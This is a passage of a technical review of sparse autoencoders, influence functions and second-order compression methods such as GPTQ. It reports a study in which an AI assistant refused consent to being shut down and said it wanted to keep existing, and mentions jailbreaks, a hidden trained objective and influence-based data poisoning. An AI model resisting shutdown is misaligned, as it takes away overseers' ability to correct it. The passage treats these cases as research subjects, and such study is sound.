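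If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a sparse combination of dictionary elements, and sparse coding should recover them. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) connects this to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Under suitable conditions, K active features out of N can be recovered from a number of dimensions proportional to K log(N/K). For 50 active features out of a million, K log(N/K) is about 500, and large language models have thousands of dimensions per layer.

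But a separate search for every activation vector would be far too slow for the billions of tokens in a typical training run. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a learned encoder:

a = φ(Wx + b),  x̂ = Da + c

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and φ sets most entries of the code to zero. Gradient descent trains the encoder and the dictionary together, on the same kind of objective as before. Coding a new vector then takes one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because one training run replaces many separate optimisations. Some SAEs use the penalty |a|, which causes the shrinkage seen in the example. Others avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the k largest entries (TopK) or by learning a threshold for each feature (JumpReLU).

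A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and writing a description. Researchers can also add the feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text and see how the output changes, a technique called steering.

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on a block of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, and many of the features had a clear meaning. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published similar findings that year. Dictionaries then grew quickly. In 2024, Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. One of Anthropic's features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for its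 Gemma 2 models, each with roughly 16,000 to a million features. In a progress update that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so early researchers mostly judged SAEs by their reconstruction error and by how sensible the learned features looked. From 2025, several groups tested SAEs on practical tasks instead. The usual baseline was the linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations trained on labelled examples to detect one property. A simpler baseline was the difference in means, which is the average activations on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. More flexible classifiers, such as kernel methods, can also find concepts in activations.

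*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The detection column below gives the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of them made the total zero.

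| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The concepts came from the SAEs' own feature labels, which should have favoured the SAEs. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels explain much of the first result. Even then, the SAE did hardly better than counting words. It steered the model better than the linear probe did, but both did far worse than asking the model to mention the concept.

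In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification datasets to test whether SAEs help when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. They used validation scores to choose among five ordinary classifiers, with or without SAE probes as an extra option. With plentiful, balanced data, they selected SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the option slightly lowered average test performance. It brought no average gain with scarce or imbalanced data either. In head-to-head tests, SAE probes were no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and were worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers, who "really wanted SAEs to win", describe a pattern of promising SAE results disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

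Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests. The training requests were disguised with certain jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), and the probes were then tested on other datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. The ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the new data. Probes using a few SAE features did nearly as well on familiar data but transferred worse, even though relying on a few meaningful features should make a probe less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. Some of the useful information was missing from the SAE's reconstruction. A probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions scored 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on the new data.

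The team did find one practical use for SAEs, which was spotting misleading clues in datasets. An SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests suspiciously well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Removing such clues also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison understates what the SAE contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems without an SAE, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest. In 2025, after these results and similar ones elsewhere, the DeepMind team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research".

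### Replies to the negative results

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing test measured something else. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better, because a classifier that uses few concepts need not be more robust than one that uses many. A fairer test would let a person read the features and remove the irrelevant ones. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender, removing the gender-related features without needing data that separated gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well, which makes the task easier than it had seemed, but his objection to the probing test still holds. It does not settle how often suitable data will be impossible to collect.

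In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenged the *AxBench* steering result. They matched SAE features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. For several forums, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, but not to prompting. Because their method selects the concepts as well as the features, it shows that an SAE contains some good steering directions, but not that it has one for every concept a user might want. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in products.

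A transcoder uses sparse features to predict the output of one of the network's blocks from that block's input. It approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point, and this makes it possible to trace how one feature influences the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to several later layers. In 2025, Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show the active features for one prompt and how strongly each affects the others. In one graph, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated features for Texas before the model answered "Austin". Such graphs need heavy pruning and some manual adjustment before a person can read them. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would change the overall picture soon.

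### Bringing back the iterative search

The weakness might also lie in the encoder. An SAE with a fixed threshold detects each element by checking whether a single weighted sum of the inputs exceeds that threshold. In the three-element dictionary, d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, so any sum that rises with d₃ must also rise with d₁ or d₂, and a strong enough signal from one of those will activate the d₃ feature by mistake. A TopK encoder compares the elements with each other, but it chooses them all at once. With k = 2 and the dictionary elements as its weights, it would pick both d₃ and d₂ for the signal (1.2, 1.6), although d₃ alone explains it. Matching pursuit would pick d₃ first and subtract its contribution, leaving nothing for a second element to explain.

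O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. When there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, no encoder of the usual one-pass form can recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing guarantees that an exact solution exists. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. Encoders with an extra layer did better in tests on synthetic data, and more expressive encoders also found features in GPT-2 that were easier to interpret.

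Costa and colleagues returned to matching pursuit itself. Each layer of their encoder, MP-SAE, performs one round of the algorithm, and gradient descent trains the dictionary through all the rounds. On images of handwritten digits, with ten elements per image, MP-SAE's reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of standard SAEs levelled off. The standard SAEs learned dictionaries of nearly orthogonal elements, which a one-pass encoder can handle. MP-SAE learned overlapping elements but selected dissimilar ones for each image, usually starting with a whole-digit shape and then adding pen strokes.

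Overlap matters if a model organises its concepts in a hierarchy, for example with similar directions for different breeds of dog and a separate direction for "animal". A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested this on artificial concept trees. Only MP-SAE preserved both the similarity within a level and the separation between levels. It also lets users add elements after training, and the error falls at each step, whereas SAEs built for a fixed number of elements often get worse when that number changes.

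*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant of matching pursuit that readjusts all the chosen weights after each step, to code language-model activations with an already trained dictionary. On two models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, the resulting codes preserved more of the model's ability to predict text than the trained encoder's codes did, especially when the dictionary was heavily compressed. But the older algorithm is still slow. It processed 13,000 tokens a second on one GPU, compared with 1.8 million for the trained encoder. Because it is about 140 times slower, it suits a careful study of selected texts better than live monitoring.

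### Where sparse autoencoders stand in late 2026

Better codes do not guarantee that the features mean anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Real features can also be misleading. A feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "snake" because a feature for snakes activates instead. Because of this effect, called absorption, an inactive feature does not prove that the information is absent.

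Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They recommend starting with a well-tuned linear probe when the property to detect is already known, and trying simple steering directions before training an SAE. In one benchmark they discuss, which tested steering a model to answer in a chosen language, a difference in means scored 84.5 when computed directly from the activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE features. They also warn that successfully steering with a feature does not prove that the model normally uses it, because the intervention can work through an otherwise inactive pathway.

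On their account, SAEs are most useful for exploration, when researchers want one set of features that they can reuse across many questions or do not yet know what to look for. A linear probe cannot find a concept that nobody has thought of, because training the probe requires labelled examples. But Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an auditing game, in which teams looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model.

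Developers continue to build SAEs for newer models, including Qwen-Scope, which presents sparse features as tools for developing language models, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates written explanations of SAE features and cites work on natural language autoencoders, which explain activations directly in words. Sparse coding is widely used again, but it has mostly performed worse than methods that need less compute at detecting or steering known concepts. It is plausibly better at finding unknown concepts, though there is little comparative evidence for this.

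## Influence functions: from robust statistics to tracing model behaviour to training data

A sparse autoencoder can show which features are active while a model answers, but not which training examples led it to answer that way. Researchers estimate the effect of training examples with influence functions, which describe how a fitted model would change if one data point were given slightly more or less weight. Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd data points can distort a result.

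### One outlier in an average

The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4, and without the 10 the mean is 2. We can estimate that change from the original fit alone by giving the 10 a weight of w and each of the others a weight of 1. The mean is then (6 + 10w)/(3 + w), and its slope at w = 1 is 1.5, so lowering w from 1 to 0 should lower the mean by about 1.5, to 2.5. This estimate is higher than the true mean of 2 because the slope gets steeper as w falls. The error shrinks in larger datasets. With 1,000 numbers, the estimated effect of removing one is only 0.1 per cent too small.

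Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used this kind of slope to compare statistical estimators. The mean is fragile by this standard, since changing the 10 to 10,000 raises it from 4 to 2,501.5, while the median stays at 2.5. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, developed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a fitted regression. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect the unusual features of a few cases more than the overall pattern. Their datasets were tiny, including one with 24 data points used to fit a model with 10 parameters.

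Statisticians kept the method, but machine learning researchers had made little use of it before 2017.

### The inverse Hessian in the general formula

For a model with parameters θ, let L(z, θ) be the error on training example z, and let f be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The influence of z on f is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where ∇ marks a gradient and H is the Hessian of the average training error. On the right, ∇L gives the direction in which the example's error rises. The inverse Hessian converts this into a movement of the parameters, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in f. Multiplying the result by −1/N estimates the effect of removing one of N examples.

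In the averaging example, θ is the mean and the error on each number is ½(θ − z)². The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence of the 10 on θ is 6. Multiplying by −¼ gives −1.5, as before.

The Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples resist a change. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows its importance using a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When the inverse Hessian was left out of the calculation, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7, but including it showed that many of those images made the model worse at recognising it.

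For large networks, the inverse Hessian was too large to compute. The direct alternative, retraining without each example in turn, requires one training run per example. The derivation of influence functions also assumes that the training error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions are usually false for neural networks.

### Koh and Liang's iterative method

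The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector. Koh and Liang computed this product from the Hessian-vector products that Pearlmutter had made cheap in 1994. One of their two methods, now known as LiSSA, starts with the vector v and repeatedly applies

r ← v + (1 − H)r

If H is the single number 0.5 and v is 1, the successive results are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 1 divided by 0.5, or 2. In a network, each round estimates H from one or a few randomly chosen examples and takes about as long as computing a gradient. Once the program has the product for a query, it can compare that product with the gradient of every training example.

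For a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, influence function estimates closely matched the effect of removing an image and retraining. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86, even though training had not converged.

Koh and Liang also used the method to find faults in training data. They built a model to predict hospital readmission from data that included only four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that identified a patient as a child.

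### Fragile estimates in deep networks

These results did not carry over well to larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on progressively larger models. For the hardest test digit, the correlation was 0.95 in a small network like Koh and Liang's and 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. The small network's correlation fell to 0.41 without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

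Part of the trouble was the retraining itself. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes over *all* its data, the error on one test image changed by 0.679. One training image among 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that large, so the benchmark mostly measured the effect of extra training.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch into five parts. Two are errors, one from the straight-line estimate, which gave 2.5 instead of 2 for the average, and one from approximating the inverse. The other three arise because the estimate and the retraining measure different things. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum. Retraining also continues the learning that the original run left unfinished. Finally, practical methods add a damping term λ to the Hessian so that it has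 an inverse, and this term favours small changes to the parameters.

Damping adds a constant λ to each curvature before the Hessian is inverted, so it matters most in directions with little curvature. With λ = 1, the inverse factor for a curvature of 100 falls only from 1/100 to 1/101, but for a curvature of 1 it falls from 1 to ½, which halves the movement in that direction.

The three differences accounted for most of the mismatch in every task, so Bae and colleagues proposed a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Computing it involves starting from the trained network and raising the error on the chosen example, while penalising changes to the parameters and to the predictions on the training data. The practical formula, which replaces H with a simplified Hessian plus damping, gives the exact slope of this response. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated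 with three versions of removing a training example, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the last column are much higher, though the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates are accurate, but for a different quantity than the effect of deleting data and retraining. The estimates are good enough for finding mislabelled examples, which they tested, but less useful to someone who wants to know what a developer would get by retraining without the data.

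### K-FAC and EK-FAC: one large matrix from two small ones

LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations, and it has to start again for every query. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 for training networks, replaces these iterations with a compact approximation of the curvature, which the program then inverts. During training, the program has to keep updating the inverse because the parameters change. Influence functions apply to a finished model, so the program can compute the inverse once and reuse it for every query.

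K-FAC treats each layer separately. In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢgⱼ, where aᵢ is the input's activation and gⱼ is the gradient at the output. The simplified Hessian consists of averages of products of two such gradients, aᵢgⱼ × aₖgₗ, with one entry for every pair of weights. K-FAC assumes that activations and output gradients vary independently, which allows it to replace each entry by

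average(aᵢaₖ) × average(gⱼgₗ)

The first kind of average fills an M × M matrix A, and the second fills a P × P matrix S. Their Kronecker product, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S, replaces the full matrix. Inverting this product only requires inverting A and S. For example, if A is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and S is diagonal with entries 25 and 1, the product has 100, 4, 25 and 1 on its diagonal. Its inverse has 1/100, 1/4, 1/25 and 1, which are the products of the entries in the two smaller inverses, (1/4, 1) and (1/25, 1).

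The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a² and g² are both 2 for half the examples and both 0 for the rest. The average of a²g² is 2, but K-FAC multiplies two averages of 1 and gets 1. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each of them directly. This takes M × P extra numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, at four bytes per number, the storage is:

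| Method | Numbers to store | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full curvature matrix of the layer | 10¹² | 4 TB |
| K-FAC | 2 million | 8 MB |
| EK-FAC | 3 million | 12 MB |

Inverting the full matrix would take roughly 10¹⁸ operations, while inverting the two K-FAC factors takes about 2 billion. EK-FAC still needs three times as much memory as the layer's own weights, and more when M and P differ. For the largest models, EK-FAC users split each layer into smaller blocks.

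### Influence at 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied EK-FAC to four of Anthropic's language models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence studies had 300 million. On the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than a plain comparison of gradients. In tests with ten queries on smaller networks, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA.

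The gradients of the training examples then became the bottleneck. Computing them for the whole training set would take as much computation as training the model, and a simple program would repeat the work for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried narrowing the search to 10,000 passages that shared words with the query, but this misses influential passages that are worded differently. Alternatively, they compressed the query gradients until hundreds fitted in memory and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. They scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens this way, a fraction of the training data.

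In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to go on existing and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a crew prepares to leave behind Hal, a ship's computer that seems lonely. The next described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues take such patterns as evidence that the model imitates characters and situations in its training data, rather than planning for its own survival.

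That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is indirect. The refusal came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the analysis covered smaller models before fine-tuning and left out their attention layers. The passages therefore help explain how a model could learn to give such an answer more than why the assistant gave it.

The influence was also spread across many passages, so the answers did not come from a handful of memorised ones. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage scored above 1 for any of eight queries. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of the passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Word order mattered more than expected, since a passage had almost no influence when the words related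 to the answer came before those related to the prompt.

### Smaller gradients, two-stage training and sampling

Full gradients are so large that loading them from disk takes longer than computing them again. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) introduced LoGra, which compresses gradients using the same product structure as K-FAC. A layer's gradient is built from input activations and output gradients, so LoGra shrinks both before multiplying them. Reducing 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs to 64 each leaves 4,096 numbers per token instead of about 17 million. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion-token dataset, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as methods that need more computation and used a fifth of the GPU memory, with competitive accuracy.

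*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to models trained in more than one stage, so that researchers can trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to its pretraining data. Its test of EK-FAC used a model with under 2 million analysed parameters. Leaving out attention, as Grosse and colleagues had done, lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper describes this loss as acceptable for large models, but it is not negligible.

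Bayesian influence functions estimate influence without the Hessian by sampling many parameter settings close to the trained ones, favouring settings that keep the training error low. A training example is influential if its error and the query's error tend to rise and fall together across the samples. When the training error is shaped like a simple bowl, the covariance between the two errors agrees with the inverse-Hessian formula, apart from sign and scale. This method avoids matrix inversion, but it requires running the model on every example for every sample.

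### Tests with controlled training data

Agreement with the PBRF shows that an approximation computes its target well, but not that the top-ranked examples taught the model the behaviour in question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then picked the test questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked whether influence functions ranked the withheld sentences highly.

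For one pattern, words such as "anymore" that need a negation, removing the relevant sentences cut accuracy from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model had clearly learned the pattern from those sentences. The share of withheld sentences among the ten most influential varied widely:

| What the model learned | Best share in the top ten, % |
|---|---|
| "There are few", but not "there are all" | 86 |
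| Word order in "which" questions, and words that need a negation | up to 51 |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30 |
| Facts, model trained on a general corpus | 35 |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26 |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts, and leaving out curvature consistently gave the worst results. So including the Hessian term helps, even when it is approximated. But BM25, a standard keyword search that needs no access to the model, found the "himself" sentences perfectly and tied with the best method on "which" questions. It did worse on the other patterns and on facts. Judged by whether another method gives equal quality with less computation, influence functions are competitive only for some questions.

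A low score in this test is not always a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" can teach a model something about "the boy hurt himself" without containing the same grammatical pattern. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for this indirect influence across 15 patterns. Retraining without the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so at least some of the influence was real. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, which shows why few researchers run such checks even on small models.

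The poor results for facts are harder to excuse. When Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC to trace facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19 per cent of the top sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and another 66 per cent mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because rescaling all gradients to the same length gives extra weight to a single name in a short sentence. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only three or four points, so the models could often answer without them. Each model was also trained only once, and influence estimates can change from one training run to the next.

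### Unwanted behaviour and practical limits

Safety researchers hope to use influence functions to find the training data behind a harmful trait, then remove or change that data. The choice of f, the quantity being traced, is a weak point. If f is the probability of one bad answer, the highest-ranked training examples may share the answer's subject rather than the harmful trait. Kowal and colleagues found this in *Concept Influence* (2026), and traced the trait more directly by measuring influence on the model's internal representation of it. Their method connects influence functions with the probes and sparse features that interpretability researchers already use.

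Curvature can also improve steering. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses influence to weight the data for a steering direction, and argues that the curvature correction favours effects specific to the concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

Deleting the training examples identified as influential may not fix the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies of language models have found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of deleting or reweighting data. The paper therefore also tests rewriting the responses in the selected fine-tuning examples, which changes what the model learns from them instead of removing them.

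Attackers can use influence functions to choose and alter training examples. Koh and Liang targeted one test image at a time. By changing a single training image too slightly for a person to notice, they made an image classifier fail on 57 per cent of the test images it had previously got right. They retrained only the last layer, which makes the attack easier. Infusion, a 2026 method that also uses influence functions this way, reliably changed behaviour only in vision models.

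Influence scores may also affect how much developers pay the owners of training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim, and that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture. Outsiders often cannot check such a claim because the calculation needs both the model's parameters and its training data, and most developers of open-weight models release the parameters but not the data.

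## Second-order methods: from Optimal Brain Surgeon to GPTQ and Muon

Influence functions use the inverse Hessian to study a finished model. Engineers can also use it to compress a model after training or to take better steps during training. Optimal Brain Surgeon, a compression method from the early 1990s, is back in use with its formulas unchanged. Muon, a training algorithm, has begun to replace AdamW, but researchers disagree about whether it works because of curvature.

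### Optimal Brain Surgeon

A trained network usually has more weights than it needs. Pruning sets some of them to zero to save memory and computation. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork showed that pruning the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the Hessian H to work out how much error removing each weight would cause and how the remaining weights should change to compensate.

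At the end of training the error is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero, and a small change δ in the weights raises the error by about ½δᵀHδ. To remove weight q, the change must satisfy δ_q = −w_q. The cheapest such change minimises

½δᵀHδ + λ(δ_q + w_q)

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number chosen so that the condition holds. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = −λH⁻¹e_q, where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The condition then fixes λ at w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq, so

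δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q,  cost = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

Suppose the Hessian H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the two weights are 1 and 1.2. The inverse of H has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Removing the smaller weight raises the error by 1/2 = 0.5, and removing the larger one raises it by 1.44/4 = 0.36, so the larger one should be removed. The weights change by −0.6 × (−1, 2) = (0.6, −1.2), which moves the surviving weight from 1 to 1.6. Without that adjustment, removing the larger weight would raise the error by 0.72. Optimal Brain Damage, which Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1990, used only the diagonal of the Hessian and did not adjust the surviving weights.

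Hassibi and Stork compared several pruning methods on a nine-weight network that computes "exclusive or", and only theirs deleted the right weight every time. On three benchmark logic problems, it needed only 14, 15 and 4 weights to match the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39. It also cut a network for pronouncing English text from 5,546 weights to 1,560, with some retraining along the way, and the test error fell by about 11 per cent.

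They built up the inverse Hessian one training example at a time, using the Woodbury identity, which S4 also uses. This avoids inverting the Hessian directly, but the program still has to store the whole inverse, which had about 31 million entries for the pronunciation network. In a follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues were already exploring a version that needed less computation and storage. Removing the smallest weights requires no Hessian, and this method extended most easily to large models.

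### A separate problem for each row

In *Optimal Brain Compression*, Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022) made the method practical by giving it an easier target than the training error. They ran a small sample of data through the model, recorded the inputs X to a layer with weights W, and looked for compressed weights Ŵ that kept the layer's outputs close to the originals by minimising ‖WX − ŴX‖².

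Each row of W produces one output, so removing a weight affects only the error of its own row. A layer with 4,096 rows of 4,096 weights therefore splits into 4,096 separate least-squares problems. Each row's Hessian is 2XXᵀ, which has 17 million entries, compared with 280 trillion for the full layer's Hessian. The row Hessian depends only on the inputs X, so it starts out the same for every row. The error is exactly quadratic and starts at zero, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas, which are approximate for a whole network, are exact here. After each removal, one step of Gaussian elimination updates the inverse Hessian.

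With this method, one GPU could prune ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million parameters, in a little over an hour. The drawback is that the new Hessian shows only how a change affects the layer's outputs, not which of those outputs matter for the model's final answer.

The same formulas work for quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. The rounding error takes the place of w_q, and the weights not yet rounded move to compensate. Suppose both weights in the example are 1.4 and only whole numbers are allowed. Ordinary rounding gives 1 and 1, which increases the loss by 0.4. If the program instead rounds the first weight to 1 and then adjusts the second to 1.8, the second rounds to 2, and the loss increases by 0.1.

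### GPTQ and SparseGPT

Optimal Brain Compression was still too slow for models with billions of parameters. At each step it picked the weight that would add the least error, so every row had its own order and soon needed its own inverse. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) found that the order hardly matters in large layers. The greedy order leaves the hardest weights for last, when few others remain to compensate for them. In the example above, it would start with the second weight and end with an error of 0.2 instead of 0.1. GPTQ rounds every row from left to right, so all the rows can share one sequence of inverses. For a layer 4,096 weights wide, this cuts the work by a factor of up to about 4,000.

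The next obstacle was memory traffic. Adjusting the whole matrix after every column takes only a few operations for each number moved, so the GPU sits idle while data is transferred. GPTQ works through 128 columns at a time and adjusts the rest of the matrix once per block. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but quantizing very large models becomes about ten times faster. Repeated updates to the inverse also accumulated numerical errors, which almost always ruined at least a few layers in models above a few billion parameters. GPTQ avoids this by computing the parts of the inverse it needs in advance, using Cholesky decomposition, a stable standard method.

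In 2022, GPTQ could compress a model with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one GPU, with little increase in perplexity. Simple rounding, the only method that others had applied to models of that size, preserved accuracy at 8 bits but not at 3 or 4. A more elaborate method took three hours to compress a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Compressing the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 3 reduces their size from 326 GB, which requires several GPUs, to a little over 60 GB, which fits on one. Text generation also ran about 3.25 times faster on one type of GPU and 4.5 times faster on a cheaper one, because each token required loading less data.

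Pruning is harder to speed up this way, because different rows lose different weights and so can't share an inverse. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) solved this by again working from left to right and adjusting only the weights to the right of each removed one. All rows then share the same inverses, although fewer weights are available to compensate. SparseGPT removed 50 to 60 per cent of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours on one GPU, with only a small loss of accuracy and no retraining. Removing the smallest weights instead preserved accuracy only when up to 10 per cent of them were removed, and failed completely beyond 30 per cent. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. However, the zeros were scattered, and the GPUs of the time ran faster only with regular patterns, such as two zeros in every four weights. The smaller models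 lost some accuracy when that pattern was imposed.

GPTQ is still used as a baseline in 2026. *G²PTQ* (2026), which proposes a different way of compensating for rounding errors, includes it as one of its baselines. This doesn't show that GPTQ is the best quantiser available, since researchers usually choose baselines they hope to beat. But GPTQ meets the standard for a revival because it gave better quality than simple rounding at the same number of bits, with a practical amount of computation.

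### AdamW, the natural gradient and Shampoo

Training is a harder setting for second-order methods. GPTQ can compute a layer's Hessian once, but during training the curvature changes with every update. Newton's method can also step uphill where the curvature is negative, because dividing the gradient by a negative number reverses the step.

The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s, avoids this problem by using the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian. This matrix measures how strongly a small change in the parameters affects the model's predictions, and it never gives negative curvature. For a model that predicts heads with probability p, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01. The same gradient therefore produces a step about 1/25 as large at 0.01, where a change of 0.01 would double the predicted probability.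 But the Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so large networks need an approximation such as K-FAC.

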